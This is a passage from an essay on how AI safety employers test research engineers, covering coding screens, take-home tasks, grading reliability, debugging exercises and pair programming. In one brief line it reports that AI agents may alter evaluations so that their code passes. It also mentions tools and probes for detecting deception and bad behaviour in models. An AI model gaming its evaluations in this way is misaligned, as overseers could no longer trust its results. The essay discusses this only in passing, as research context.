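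Mroczka's *How well do LeetCode ratings predict interview performance?* compares the LeetCode records of almost 700 users of interviewing.io, which sells interview practice, with their results in mock and real interviews on its platform. The number of problems solved correlated 0.27 with a user's performance percentile, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The gains flattened out at around 500 problems. Solving hard problems was associated with larger gains than solving medium ones, but stronger programmers are also more likely to attempt hard problems. Mroczka acknowledges that a correlation like this can't show how much the practice itself helped.

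Practice is a problem when it raises a candidate's score without making them a more fluent programmer. One of Bell and colleagues' respondents described interview preparation as a separate skill from real work, and said it involved memorising solutions. An employer would then partly be selecting people who have time to practise. Live interviews seem to be unreliable even for practised candidates. Bell and colleagues cite an interviewing.io analysis in which only 20% of people performed consistently from one interview to the next.

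Staged screens are harder to memorise, and CodeSignal says it varies the tasks and checks for plagiarism. But Anthropic's candidates have reported closely related projects for years. Taro's *Senior Software Engineer Interview Experience* (2024) mentions an in-memory banking database, and Glassdoor's *Software Engineer Interview* (2025) mentions another in-memory database. The interviewing.io guide describes a bank with several transaction types and says the question has circulated widely. Candidates who have read CodeSignal's public sample know that they may have to handle expiry times and a rollback, and can prepare the right data structure before the test. Their preparation then looks like the foresight of the second candidate in the database example.

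### Reasoning, personality and puzzles

If a puzzle mostly measures general reasoning, it will share the modest validity of cognitive tests. In *How Does Cognitive Capability and Personality Influence Problem Solving*, Hidellaarachchi, Baltes and Grundy (2026) tested the link between reasoning and problem solving, using data collected in 2024 and 2025 from 40 software practitioners and 40 software engineering students. Participants filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire and took a three-minute reasoning test, which asks whether statements such as "A follows B" are true of a pair of letters. They then answered nine interview-style questions with no time limit, none of which required writing a program. Six were about code, such as tracing a loop or the state of a hash table, and three were logic puzzles.

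Accuracy on the reasoning test had a correlation of 0.41 with the number of questions answered correctly. The correlation was 0.39 for conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and thorough, and 0.32 for openness to experience. Neuroticism had a small negative correlation (−0.23). Both ability tests were very short and therefore noisy, so the true correlation with reasoning may well be higher than 0.41. The correlation with conscientiousness is more surprising, and it might be weaker in a real interview, where a time limit leaves less room for careful checking.

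The students did better than the practitioners, averaging 5.2 correct answers out of nine against 3.8, although their reasoning scores were no higher. They may have done better because of recent coursework, or because only 57.5% of the practitioners were developers, while the rest included managers and testers. The students also took the test up to a year later, online and without a time limit, so they could have had more help from AI tools. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that work experience raises puzzle scores. The study didn't measure job performance, so it can't show whether the puzzles would pick better engineers.

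### Keeping the tests or dropping them

The strongest practical argument for an automated screen is that it saves engineers' time. Giving 1,000 applicants a one-hour algorithm interview takes 1,000 hours of engineers' time, while an automated screen takes almost none. According to CodeSignal's brochure, the customer that replaced its phone screen saved more than 15,000 engineering hours. An automated screen also applies the same scoring rules to every applicant, which removes disagreement between graders, although scores still vary by chance with the day and the task.

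Much of the remaining burden falls on applicants, since the same 1,000 people would spend up to 1,500 hours in total on a 90-minute screen. Some refuse, including a machine-learning engineer with more than ten years' experience who told Taro (2024) that they had opened Anthropic's test, found it arbitrary and closed it. CodeSignal reports that 93% of its customer's invited candidates completed the assessment, so refusals may be rare, but those who refuse could be the people with the best alternatives. Romaniuk cites a meta-analysis of 86 samples in which candidates were more inclined to accept an offer if they thought well of the selection process, and generally preferred interviews and work samples to less job-related tests.

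Coding tests also used to be hard to bluff. An applicant can exaggerate on a CV or claim a colleague's project as their own, but someone who couldn't program had little chance of writing 100 lines of working code in 90 minutes. AI tools that can write the answers have made bluffing much easier. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software-industry newsletter, Meta's interviewers must now record whether they suspect cheating in nearly every type of interview.

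A general test can also be fairer to people from other fields. Anthropic says about half of its technical staff had no machine-learning experience before they joined, and its fellowship doesn't require any. Many people like this would fail a test full of PyTorch because of gaps they could fill in a few months.

Apollo's rule against LeetCode-style interviews reflects the opposite view. Apollo still asks for strong software engineers in the advert that contains the rule, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, so its objection is to the format. It also wants people who have designed and run experiments and can test alternative explanations for a finding, which neither a Two Sum problem nor a database exercise would reveal. Like Anthropic's praise for its own screen, the rule is an employer's judgement about what works, and the advert contains no evidence that Apollo's hires turned out better.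 The policy also takes a lot of staff time, because people have to conduct three technical interviews with each candidate who gets that far. A small organisation can manage that for a short list of applicants with relevant experience, but would struggle to do it for thousands of newcomers.

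## Take-home machine-learning tasks

In a take-home task, candidates have time to read and explore, use their own tools, and hand in work for the employer to grade. In machine learning, this is usually code and a short write-up of results. The usual argument for the format, given in Huyen's *Alternative interview formats*, is that machine learning is still largely empirical, so people who know the concepts can't necessarily get things done. An employer might ask candidates to reproduce a paper or solve a problem related to its products. Candidates can look up whatever they like but should be ready to defend every design choice.

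Having hours instead of minutes lets a candidate look at the data before running anything. Anthropic made a similar case for a take-home it gave to performance engineers, who make code run faster, arguing that engineers at work rarely face a deadline of less than an hour. Familiar tools matter too. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a 90-minute MATS test in 2026 on writing evaluations of language-model outputs, in which the applicant had to use the AI assistant provided. The applicant found the instructions confusing and the assistant poor, struggled for much of the test, and scored 435 out of 600, but still won a place with OpenAI's safety team. That score partly measures how quickly the applicant adapted to an unfamiliar interface. A written product also lets two people grade the same work independently.

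### Four kinds of task

Employers rarely publish their take-homes, probably because candidates could then prepare answers. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* describes the company's take-home only as a focused, independent exercise close to the job. Training programmes are more open about their exercises, which give a fair idea of what take-homes contain.

In the simplest tasks, candidates implement a known method. Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, ran a machine-learning bootcamp in January and August 2022. Its call for applicants, *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment*, describes a carefully constructed curriculum in which people learn by implementing small things. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre, has used a similar task in a two-hour online test for interns. According to yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences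 Results*, applicants chose one of three algorithms to implement. yeedrag picked byte-pair encoding, which builds a language model's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair of symbols, and got full marks, but had heard that another option was very hard. Two equally good programmers could therefore get different scores by choosing different problems. Implementation tasks are easy to grade because the right output is known, but for the same reason they reveal little about a candidate's judgement.

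Reproducing a published result is harder, because a mismatch could come from the candidate's code, the settings or the original paper. ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp whose alumni have gone on to Apollo, METR and UK AISI, teaches many of its topics this way. *New ARENA material*, a post from early 2026, describes exercises of one to two days each. In one, students reproduce two papers on finding signs of truth and deception inside a language model. In another, they work out why an attempt to steer a model's behaviour failed. The post justifies such exercises by noting that AI agents quickly write decent code and evaluations, but may then alter the evaluations so that the code passes.

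Candidates who build an evaluation must also decide what to measure. ARENA's students use Inspect to build a small version of Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another over many turns to draw out bad behaviour. Apollo advises its research applicants to practise by building evaluations in Inspect. In its advert for an Evaluations Engineer, Apollo instead suggests running existing evaluations and using the results to compare models. This takes less design work, but candidates still have to decide whether a difference between two models is real.

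In an open-ended investigation, candidates also choose the hypothesis, and sometimes the whole problem. For Constellation's Astra fellowship, the applicant yeedrag received a topic and had five hours to come up with hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* describes a much longer task. Nanda supervises MATS fellows and leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. In 2025 his applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours for a summary. He was looking for a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both.

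### A two-hour task, worked through

Suppose an employer sends out the following task.

> You have a small open-weight language model and a file of 1,000 statements such as "Lyon is a city in France". Half are true and half are false, and each is about a different city. Train a linear probe on the model's activations to tell the true statements from the false ones. How well does it work, and what does the result show about the model? Use any tools you like, and spend no more than two hours. Send your code and one page of findings.

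Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on them. For each statement, the candidate runs the model, saves the activations at the last word in one of its layers, and fits

p = σ(w·h + b),

where p is the estimated probability that the statement is true, h the list of activations, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function again. Training finds the w and b that best fit the labelled statements. If the probe then classifies new statements well, the activations contain something that goes along with truth. Safety researchers use the same method on harder problems. For *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Apollo's researchers fitted such a classifier to contrasting pairs of examples. To judge a new response, they averaged the probe's scores over its words and compared the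 average with a threshold.

The employer's file has a flaw that isn't described in the prompt. Whoever wrote the false statements took the wrong countries from a short list, so some countries appear mostly in false statements. A classifier given only the country's name can label 80% of the statements correctly without using any facts about geography.

In a weak submission, the candidate trains a probe on 800 statements, tests it on the other 200, repeats this for each of the model's 24 layers and reports the best accuracy, 96%. The code is tidy and runs first time, and the page of findings has a good chart of accuracy by layer. The candidate concludes that the model has an internal sense of truth that could serve as a lie detector, but does not consider what else might separate the true statements from the false ones. Choosing the best layer on the test statements also makes the accuracy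 look slightly higher than it would be on new data.

A strong candidate starts by reading fifty statements and notices that the same few countries keep appearing in the false ones. A baseline that uses only the words scores 80%, and the probe scores 95%. The candidate then selects 400 statements in which each country appears equally often in true and false ones, trains on half of them, and tests on the other half, choosing the layer without looking at the test half. The word baseline drops to about 50%, the same as guessing, and the probe drops to 72%. To check whether the probe had too little training data, the candidate retrains it on 200 statements from the original file, where it still reaches 92%. Most of the probe's drop must therefore come from removing the country shortcut.

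This candidate reports 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 78%. The candidate writes that the activations carry some information about whether a city and a country match, and that the shortcut explained about half of the original improvement over guessing. Because every statement had the same form, the candidate makes no claim about truth in general and suggests testing other kinds of statement next.

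A grader could score the two submissions like this, with up to five points in each row:

| Criterion | What earns full marks | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Code that runs and reads the intended activations; test data kept out of training and the choice of layer | 5 | 3 |
| Baselines | Comparisons with guessing and with a classifier that sees only the words | 5 | 0 |
| Checks | A look at the raw data; tests of other explanations; a margin of error | 4 | 0 |
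| Honest reporting | Conclusions no broader than the evidence; limits and open questions stated | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 19 | 4 |

The strong submission loses a point for relying on a single random split of the data. An employer that looked only at accuracy would prefer the weak submission, which has 96% accuracy to the strong one's 72%. An employer that graded only correctness would score the two submissions two points apart. The other three rows account for nearly all of the difference. They cover much of what the scheming team needed when its scorer produced a false +0.40, but they are also the hardest rows to grade consistently.

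### Grading noise

Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, measured how much graders who share a rubric disagree. They divided 28 graders into seven groups of four, and each group graded 40 Java programs by first-year students. For the open-ended assignment, students had to build a simulation of predators and prey and add features of their own.

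Agreement among graders was very poor. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the groups averaged 0.22 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. One program opened three windows, including one that did nothing visible. Two graders marked it down to a D and a C−, while two others focused on its extra features and gave it a B+ and an A+. Individual graders were also inconsistent. Each group received one program twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Their correctness grades changed by nearly two steps on average, roughly the difference between an A and a B+.

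These results probably exaggerate the problem for a safety team. The graders were students, and 21 of them had never graded before. Most programs also got high grades, which lowers alpha. Agreement was about 0.6 on a statistic less sensitive to this, still below the usual standard. But a machine-learning take-home is at least as open-ended as the assignment these students graded, and a rubric alone won't make experienced engineers agree. Messer and colleagues review earlier research that found rubrics more reliable when they are specific to the task and come with graded examples or training. The two probe submissions above could serve as graded examples.

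Employers can also average several graders' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average,

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where r is the reliability of one grader and k the number of graders. With r = 0.60 and two graders, R is 1.20/1.60, or 0.75. Observed validity shrinks with the square root of reliability, so if perfectly graded scores would correlate 0.40 with later job performance, the employer would see these correlations:

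| Graders per submission | Reliability | Observed validity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

For an employer that hires the top 10% on the task, a second grader would raise the expected performance of its hires from about 0.54 to 0.61 standard deviations above the average applicant. If grading a submission takes half an hour, this takes an extra 50 hours for every 100 submissions. That seems worthwhile for a shortlist, but a third grader would add little. If grading were much noisier, with a reliability of 0.22, the observed validity would fall to 0.19 with one grader and reach only 0.29 with four. These last figures treat the alpha of 0.22 as a reliability, which is only roughly right.

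Adding graders doesn't remove the luck of whether the task suits the candidate. Someone who has trained probes before will do well on the task above whoever grades it. Reducing that kind of noise takes more tasks, or more separate parts within one task. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between scores on the two parts of a written test of research judgement, which 394 applicants took in 2026. If the parts count as equal halves, the same formula gives the whole test a reliability of about 0.78, though this estimate is too high if one grader's leniency affected both parts.

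MATS took the correlation as a sign that the parts were redundant and suggested using only one, to save applicants' time. That would cut the reliability to 0.64 and, other things being equal, lower the test's validity by about a tenth. The loss may be smaller here, because MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that the first part alone did as well as the whole test at predicting which applicants mentors would rank for an offer, with an AUC of 0.63 for both.

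MATS also has the best public data on a take-home task for AI safety applicants. Anthropic and OpenAI researchers who jointly mentor MATS fellows set applicants a five-hour research-engineering task. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* says these mentors generally want "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that, among the 87 people who completed the task, results had a correlation of 0.15 with earlier scores on the CodeSignal coding screen (95% interval −0.08 to 0.36) and 0.05 with MATS's overall application score (−0.17 to 0.26). Ratings of applicants' machine-learning engineering, taken from their applications, predicted the results no better than ratings of their general software engineering.

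These low correlations might mean the take-home measures something the other scores miss, which would be a good reason to use it. But all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction would have lowered the correlations. Any noise in the grading would also have lowered them. The data can't separate these explanations. They also compare one test with another, so they don't show whether people who did well on the take-home went on to do better research.

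### Short tasks and long ones

A two-hour task can include one experiment on data that the employer supplies, but it is too short for choosing a research question, keeping a long training run going or recovering from a failed idea. Nanda's 12-hour task leaves time for at least some of this. He calls it a fairly realistic simulation of research and says it helps him find the best applicants, not just those who look good on paper. Five of the eight fellows he mentored in an earlier cohort had little experience of interpretability and were, in his view, doing fantastically, but nobody knows how the applicants he rejected would have done.

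Nanda also admits that his assessment is "super noisy", despite its length. If a two-hour task has a reliability of 0.60, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a combined reliability of 0.90 for six separate, comparable tasks, which also take 12 hours in total. A single 12-hour investigation may be much less reliable, because a bad choice of problem in the first hour can spoil the other eleven. An employer that wants a dependable score may do better with several short tasks, but only a long one shows how a candidate handles a project.

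Long tasks take up a lot of applicants' time. A hundred people applying to Nanda would spend at least 1,200 hours in total, and most would be rejected. He says he designed the application to be useful whatever the outcome, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to pursue a research career. The application is more likely to be useful to newcomers who want to learn interpretability than to an experienced engineer applying to five employers.

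Applicants' own accounts suggest that tests take up only part of the time they spend applying. yeedrag spent about 60 hours on seven programmes in 2025 and got three offers. About 21 of those hours went on coding tests, work tests and Astra's research assessment. The 2026 MATS applicant estimated 35 to 40 hours for that programme alone, of which tests took four and written answers for individual mentors took 20 to 25. Both applicants were successful and wrote from memory, but for people like them, shorter essays would save more time than a shorter test. Programmes can also save applicants time by sharing results. Astra accepted yeedrag's CodeSignal score and references from MATS, and employers with similar roles could share a take-home in the same way.

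Another way to limit the burden on applicants is to keep the first task short and pay for longer ones. In an advert that closed in January 2024, METR said its first work test often took less than an hour, and that it paid for any test it expected to take two hours or more. Nanda's first task is unpaid, but he then invites about 32 people to a paid five-week online phase that ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He chooses about eight of them, largely on the results.

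However well the task pays, someone with a full-time job and small children may be unable to find 12 hours before a deadline, and Nanda warns that busy people may struggle to fit in the five-week phase. Free time can also affect the score, because a candidate who quietly spends six hours on an unsupervised two-hour task will usually hand in better work than one who keeps to the limit. The employer can release the task for a fixed two-hour window, but then candidates need two uninterrupted hours. Having candidates defend their choices afterwards, as Huyen describes, shows whether they understand the work, but not how long it took.

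There is very little evidence on who declines take-homes. MATS says it invited between 80 and 112 people to the five-hour task. If it invited 112, 22% didn't finish, but MATS doesn't report who they were or why they stopped. People who took its test of research judgement had stronger applications on average than those who didn't, but individual mentors decided whether to use that test, so the difference doesn't show that weaker applicants refused it.

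*Applicant self-selection during the hiring process*, a thesis that followed about 25,000 applicants to an American manufacturer, cites earlier findings that applicants' withdrawals can make a selection process less useful and increase its adverse impact, meaning it screens out some demographic groups more than others. Factory applicants may behave differently from research engineers. A safety team could easily check by comparing the CVs of people who decline its take-home with those of people who finish it.

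## Debugging exercises and pair programming

A debugging exercise gives the candidate a faulty program to repair. It tests the ability to work with existing code, whereas in most take-home tasks candidates write their own. The scheming team needed this ability because it started from other people's code, and its worst error was in a scorer that ran normally. Huyen considers building on someone else's code harder than writing code. Huyen lists OpenAI among the employers that use debugging exercises and says the program may be a machine-learning model.

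### Faults that leave the program running

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) defines a silent bug as one that makes a program behave wrongly without causing a crash or an error message. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives the example of someone who flips pictures left to right to get more training data, but forgets to flip the labels to match. The network can learn to recognise flipped pictures and flip its own answers, so it can still work fairly well, though worse than it should.

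Experts' code has silent bugs too. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language-model training. In two months the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of the problems were silent. *TTrace* (2025) reports three new silent bugs in NVIDIA's software for training large models, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. Evaluation code can also have bugs. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) reports that a bug in an evaluation script had changed the ranking of several home-made models.

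Quick checks miss most of these faults. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) planted up to 17 kinds of silent bug in each of 191 models. Checking that one training step finished normally caught none of them. Training on a single small batch until the model memorises it, which Karpathy and many others recommend, caught 22%. A set of 18 checks for specific faults caught 78%. The single-batch test misses many silent bugs because they don't stop the loss, a measure of the model's error, from falling. Wen and colleagues point out that a falling loss shows that a model is fitting the data it receives, but not that the data and labels are right.

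These faults are useful in a test because candidates can't get far by reading error messages. They have to know roughly what the numbers should be, notice when they're wrong, and think of a check that would find the cause. Grading should also be more consistent than for an open-ended take-home, because the interviewer planted the faults and knows the right answers.

### Four faults in a small language model

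Suppose the candidate gets a 200-line PyTorch script that trains a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in English text. A short run takes a minute, and the employer supplies the loss curve from a longer one. A correct version of the script would bring the loss down to about 4.

The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and at each position the model gives every one of them a probability. The loss is

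loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of predictions. An untrained model should have no preference among tokens, so each p is about 1/50,257 and the loss should start near ln(50,257) ≈ 10.8. A start at 30 would mean that the model was confidently wrong before it had learned anything, usually because the weights in its last layer were too large. This does happen in published code. Gwardys found image models in a standard library that started at two to six times the expected loss.

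This script's starting loss is 10.8, as it should be, but the script has four faults. None of them changes the starting loss much, because they can lower or raise the loss substantially only once the model has begun to learn.

| Fault | Loss during training | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| No causal mask | Falls to nearly 0 | Change the last token and see whether earlier predictions change |
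| Labels one place too far ahead | Levels off well above 4 | Print each input token beside the label it is compared with |
| Unscaled attention | Falls slowly and may stay above 4 | Compare the attention function with PyTorch's own |
| Gradients not cleared | Falls at first, then jumps about | Repeat one batch at a learning rate of zero and compare gradients |

The first and third faults concern attention, the step in which the model gathers information from other positions in the text. Each position has a query and each position it might look at has a key, both of them lists of d numbers. The model turns their products into weights that add up to 1:

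weights = softmax(q·k / √d).

A causal mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero. Without it, the model has access to the token it is being trained to predict and learns to copy it. Loss falls to nearly zero on both training and held-out text, because the same code processes both, so comparing the two losses doesn't expose the bug. But when the model generates new text, there is no next token to copy, and it produces nonsense. To confirm the diagnosis, the candidate changes the last token of a sentence and runs the model again. If the mask works, the predictions at all earlier positions don't change. Karpathy suggests a variant that uses gradients to trace which inputs each prediction depends on.

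The labels are wrong if the data loader shifts them by one place and the loss function shifts them again. In "The cat sat on the mat", the label for "The" should be "cat", but after the second shift it is "sat". Predicting two words ahead is harder than predicting one, so the loss falls normally at first and then levels off too high. A candidate who prints the labels as they leave the data loader will find nothing wrong, because the second shift comes later, so they have to check the labels where the loss function compares them with predictions. If the code didn't shift the labels at all, each token would be its own label, and the loss would drop to nearly zero, as it does without a causal mask.

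Dividing by √d keeps the attention scores moderate. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent and have a variance of about 1, then q·k has a standard deviation of √d, which is 8 when d is 64. If two earlier tokens have raw scores of 8 and 0, dividing by 8 gives 1 and 0, and the model splits its attention 73% to 27%. Without the division, the first token gets 99.97%. A small change in a raw score then moves the weights about 70 times less than it would with the division, so the model is slow to learn to attend to other tokens. The missing division is the hardest of the four bugs to spot in a loss curve, because a low learning rate or too small a model could look much the same.

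To isolate the missing scale, the candidate feeds the same random queries and keys into the script's attention function and PyTorch's built-in one, with the same masking in both. If the outputs differ, but agree once the candidate divides the queries by 8, the missing scale is the only cause of the difference. Amazon's system applies the same idea to each part of a training run, comparing it with a reference that the code under test did not produce.

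A gradient tells the training program how to change each weight to reduce the loss. PyTorch adds every new gradient to the ones already stored, and the training loop has to clear them before each step. If it doesn't, the update at step n uses

g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ

instead of gₙ alone. The first step is correct, but after a few hundred the model is still following directions that stopped being useful long ago. The candidate can set the learning rate to zero, so that the weights stay fixed, and run the same batch three times with all randomness switched off. The gradient should be identical each time. With this fault it doubles on the second run and triples on the third.

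The missing mask also hides the label fault, because the model copies from two places ahead and the loss still drops to nearly zero. When the candidate restores the mask, the final loss rises sharply and the label fault becomes visible. A candidate who judges each change by whether the loss falls would undo this correct repair.

### Scoring the exercise

Counting repaired faults is the simplest way to score the test, but it doesn't show how the candidate found them. An interviewer could give separate points for noticing that a loss near zero is implausible, proposing a cause, choosing a check that could disprove it, and confirming the repair. A candidate who immediately spots the uncleared gradients on reading the script may be very experienced or may have memorised a list of common mistakes. Asking them to predict how the fault affects the loss should help the interviewer tell which is true.

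Employers can also use less familiar faults. Gwardys found one in GCViT, an image model in a widely used library. The code copied some values in the wrong order, so information from one image leaked into the predictions for others in the same batch. The loss and accuracy curves would not have revealed the fault. Running one image alone and then with three others did, because its output changed.

Several small faults make a better test than one large one. If a test with one fault has a reliability of 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.63 for a test with four comparable faults. The benefit is smaller when one fault hides another, because a candidate who misses the first doesn't get a fair chance to find the second. An employer could put the faults in separate scripts, but candidates would then no longer face a situation where a correct repair makes the loss worse.

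A more basic limitation of the exercise is that the candidate knows something is wrong. At work, the hard part is often suspecting a result that looks fine. An employer could test this more directly by showing the candidate two surprising results, one real and one caused by a bug, and asking which they would publish.

A debugging script with faults only in the model also tests only part of the job. Gwardys reviewed 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow and found only three that a test of the model before training could catch. The others were crashes, questions that involved no bug, or faults elsewhere, such as in the data pipeline or the metrics. A safety team would probably learn more about a candidate by planting at least one fault in the code that scores an evaluation.

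### Candidates' reports from safety programmes

The most relevant public account, published on Exponent, comes from a candidate for Anthropic's AI safety fellowship. More than 35% of past fellows later joined the company full-time to work on safety, according to Anthropic. The candidate describes a final round with a 15-minute research brainstorm and a 55-minute exercise in Google Colab, which runs Python notebooks in a browser. In the exercise, Anthropic asked the candidate "to debug an actual LLM inference step". Inference is the stage at which a trained model produces output. Anthropic did not allow the candidate to use a language model.

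The word "debug" doesn't quite fit the exercise described. The notebook had 20 to 30 lines of Python with two empty functions, which the candidate had to fill in so that the model's output was in the right form. Elsewhere in the account, the candidate says it felt "almost like a debugging round". Completing missing code requires understanding how a language model produces text, but it isn't the same as finding a fault in code that seems to work.

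Other candidates report the same format. One who interviewed in September 2025 copied the list of rounds from Anthropic's email into a Glassdoor review. The list includes a plain Python interview and a 55-minute challenge in Colab on "prompting and engineering with LLMs". *Anthropic Interview Experience*, a post on another candidate forum, 1Point3Acres, mentions the same Colab round. The length, the tool and the general subject are therefore fairly certain. The only evidence that the round involved debugging is one anonymous person's description, which partly contradicts itself.

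Exponent's *Anthropic Interview* (2025) describes a clearer debugging test, but for a machine-learning engineer role rather than a safety role. The candidate was given a 198-line data pipeline for model training, told that it had two bugs, and asked to fix those and any others they found. They ran out of time and did not advance. This account deserves more caution. In it, the company asks about certifications and sets an exercise on a sales report with 59 rows and 1,500 columns, neither of which resembles what other Anthropic candidates describe. Exponent also gives free access to people who submit their interview experiences, so they have a reason to write one even if they don't remember the interview well.

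If several people independently give the same details, reports like these can establish that an interview round exists. They are much weaker evidence of how the employer graded it, because candidates rarely see their scores and most of those who post reports were rejected. None of the accounts describes a safety team giving a candidate a broken training script like the one above.

### Pair programming

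Huyen describes a pair-programming interview as like a traditional coding interview, except that the interviewer is willing to write code with a candidate who gets stuck so that they can continue to the next part. In coding under observation, the interviewer may ask questions but leaves the work to the candidate. An invitation to a "live coding session" could mean either format.

*Our technical hiring process*, from the San Francisco AI company Imbue, describes one version of pair programming in detail. Candidates first have a 45- to 60-minute coding interview with problems similar to LeetCode's medium and hard ones. Those who pass spend 60 to 90 minutes with a senior member of the technical staff on a much harder problem, which the two choose together at the start and neither has seen before. The problem requires no machine learning, and Imbue says it is fine if the pair doesn't write much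 code. The next stage is a two-day paid trial on a live project.

Imbue says its staff spend much of their time solving new problems together, so the session resembles the job. It also says that success on its LeetCode-style problems predicts success in its daily work. Apollo takes nearly the opposite view of such problems, and neither company has published data that would show which is right.

If a problem is new to both the candidate and the interviewer, the candidate can't have memorised the answer and the interviewer can't steer towards it. The interviewer can see whether the candidate restates the problem precisely, tries small cases and says when they are unsure. They can also see how the candidate responds to suggestions, including bad ones. An interviewer who knows the solution has to fake a mistake to test the response to a bad suggestion, but one who is still working on the problem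 will make some mistakes anyway. Noticing that a senior colleague has proposed a flawed check is a valuable skill for a research engineer, and few other formats let candidates show it.

Pair programming makes candidates hard to compare. They work on different problems with partners of different ability, and a strong partner may solve most of the problem. Even when candidates get the same problem, one interviewer might offer a hint after three minutes of silence and another after fifteen, so two equally good candidates would make different amounts of progress.

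Uneven help does modest damage if it varies at random. Suppose a session would have a reliability of 0.60 if everyone got the same help, and uneven help adds a fifth to the variance of the scores. Reliability would fall to 0.50, and an observed validity of 0.31 would fall to about 0.28. Help that depends on whom the interviewer likes is worse. In NC State's *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, the software researcher Chris Parnin warns that interviewers may give easier problems to candidates they prefer. They could also give those candidates more hints. Averaging over more interviewers wouldn't remove the bias if they all tend to prefer the same sort of person.

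The usual remedy is to write the hints in advance, give them in a fixed order after fixed delays, and deduct the same amount for each. This wouldn't work with Imbue's method, because nobody can prepare hints for a problem they haven't seen. A safety team could instead pair on a prepared script, such as the one with four faults. After ten minutes without progress on the mask, every interviewer would ask whether a loss of 0.1 is plausible for so small a model. The session would be somewhat less realistic, but it would gain much of the consistency that gives structured interviews their higher average validity.

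### The effect of being watched

Coding in front of someone may change how well a candidate does, even if that person gives no help. Behroozi, Shirolkar and colleagues tested this in *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (2020), a randomised experiment at North Carolina State University that recruited 50 computer science students, two of whom withdrew. Everyone had up to 30 minutes at a whiteboard to write code that finds the longest substring with no repeated characters, a problem that large technology companies had recently used in interviews. The researchers ran each solution on three test cases.

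Twenty-two students worked alone in a closed room. The other 26 explained their thinking aloud while an experimenter stood nearby without interrupting or helping. If a student asked whether something looked right, she would say only that they should do their best.

| | Alone | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 26 |
| Failed the task | 36% | 62% |
| Median test cases passed, out of 3 | 3 | 1 |
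| Mean test cases passed | 2.29 | 1.58 |

The difference in test cases passed was statistically significant (p = 0.038), with a moderate standardised effect of 0.57. The researchers said that performance fell by more than half, which is true of the median, but the mean fell by only about 31%. The sample was also small, and a rough 95% interval for the 25-point gap in failure rates runs from −2 to 53 points, so the true gap could be very large or close to zero. All four women who worked alone passed, and none of those who were watched did. With so few people this could easily be chance, and Parnin said that firm conclusions would need a larger sample.

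Stress is a plausible explanation. On a scale from 1 to 21, the watched students rated their frustration and stress at a median of 11, against 7 for those who worked alone. Eye-tracking glasses also recorded slower eye movements and wider pupils in the watched students, which researchers associate with stress and mental effort. *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, Behroozi's 2022 dissertation, which reprints the study, reports from recordings that students who worked alone were more likely to trace their code by hand through a test input. Many of the watched students who failed never traced theirs. If the same is true in real interviews, watching candidates discourages the checking that a safety team most wants to see.

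The students who worked alone were not watched and also didn't have to talk, so the experiment changed two things at once. *Asynchronous Technical Interviews* (Behroozi, Parnin and Brown, 2022) partly separates them. In that study, 24 graduate students recorded their screens and voices while they solved a problem and explained it with nobody present. The researchers compared them with 24 of the watched students from 2020.

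Two raters judged 83% of explanations effective among students who recorded themselves, compared with 54% among students who were watched. None of the students who recorded themselves sounded stressed overall, while a quarter of the watched students did. Half of those who recorded themselves checked their finished code against a test case, compared with 21% of the watched group. Solutions from the self-recorded group passed 79% of the tests on average, compared with 53% for the watched group. This suggests that being watched harms students more than explaining their work aloud does.

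This comparison is much less well controlled than the first. The researchers didn't assign students to the two groups at random. Those who recorded themselves had different problems, an hour instead of 30 minutes, an online editor instead of a whiteboard, and no one to stop them looking up an answer. Any of these could explain the better code, as Behroozi and colleagues largely acknowledge. The results on explanation are somewhat more convincing because the people rating stress didn't know which group a voice came from, although the squeak of a marker might sometimes have revealed it.

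Both studies used students with no job at stake. Real interviews may be more stressful, or less so if a friendly interviewer helps. The silent experimenter was nearly the opposite of a pair-programming partner, so neither result shows that pair programming lowers performance.

### Explaining work as part of the job

Employers have a good reason to ask candidates to think aloud, because they want to know how someone reached an answer. Google and Microsoft both say in their interview guides that candidates should expect it. Explaining one's work matters even more on a safety team than in most software jobs. METR wants engineers who can present results to audiences that include regulators, and colleagues need to follow an analysis to find mistakes in it. Some employers go further and say that anyone who freezes under observation will also struggle under pressure at work.

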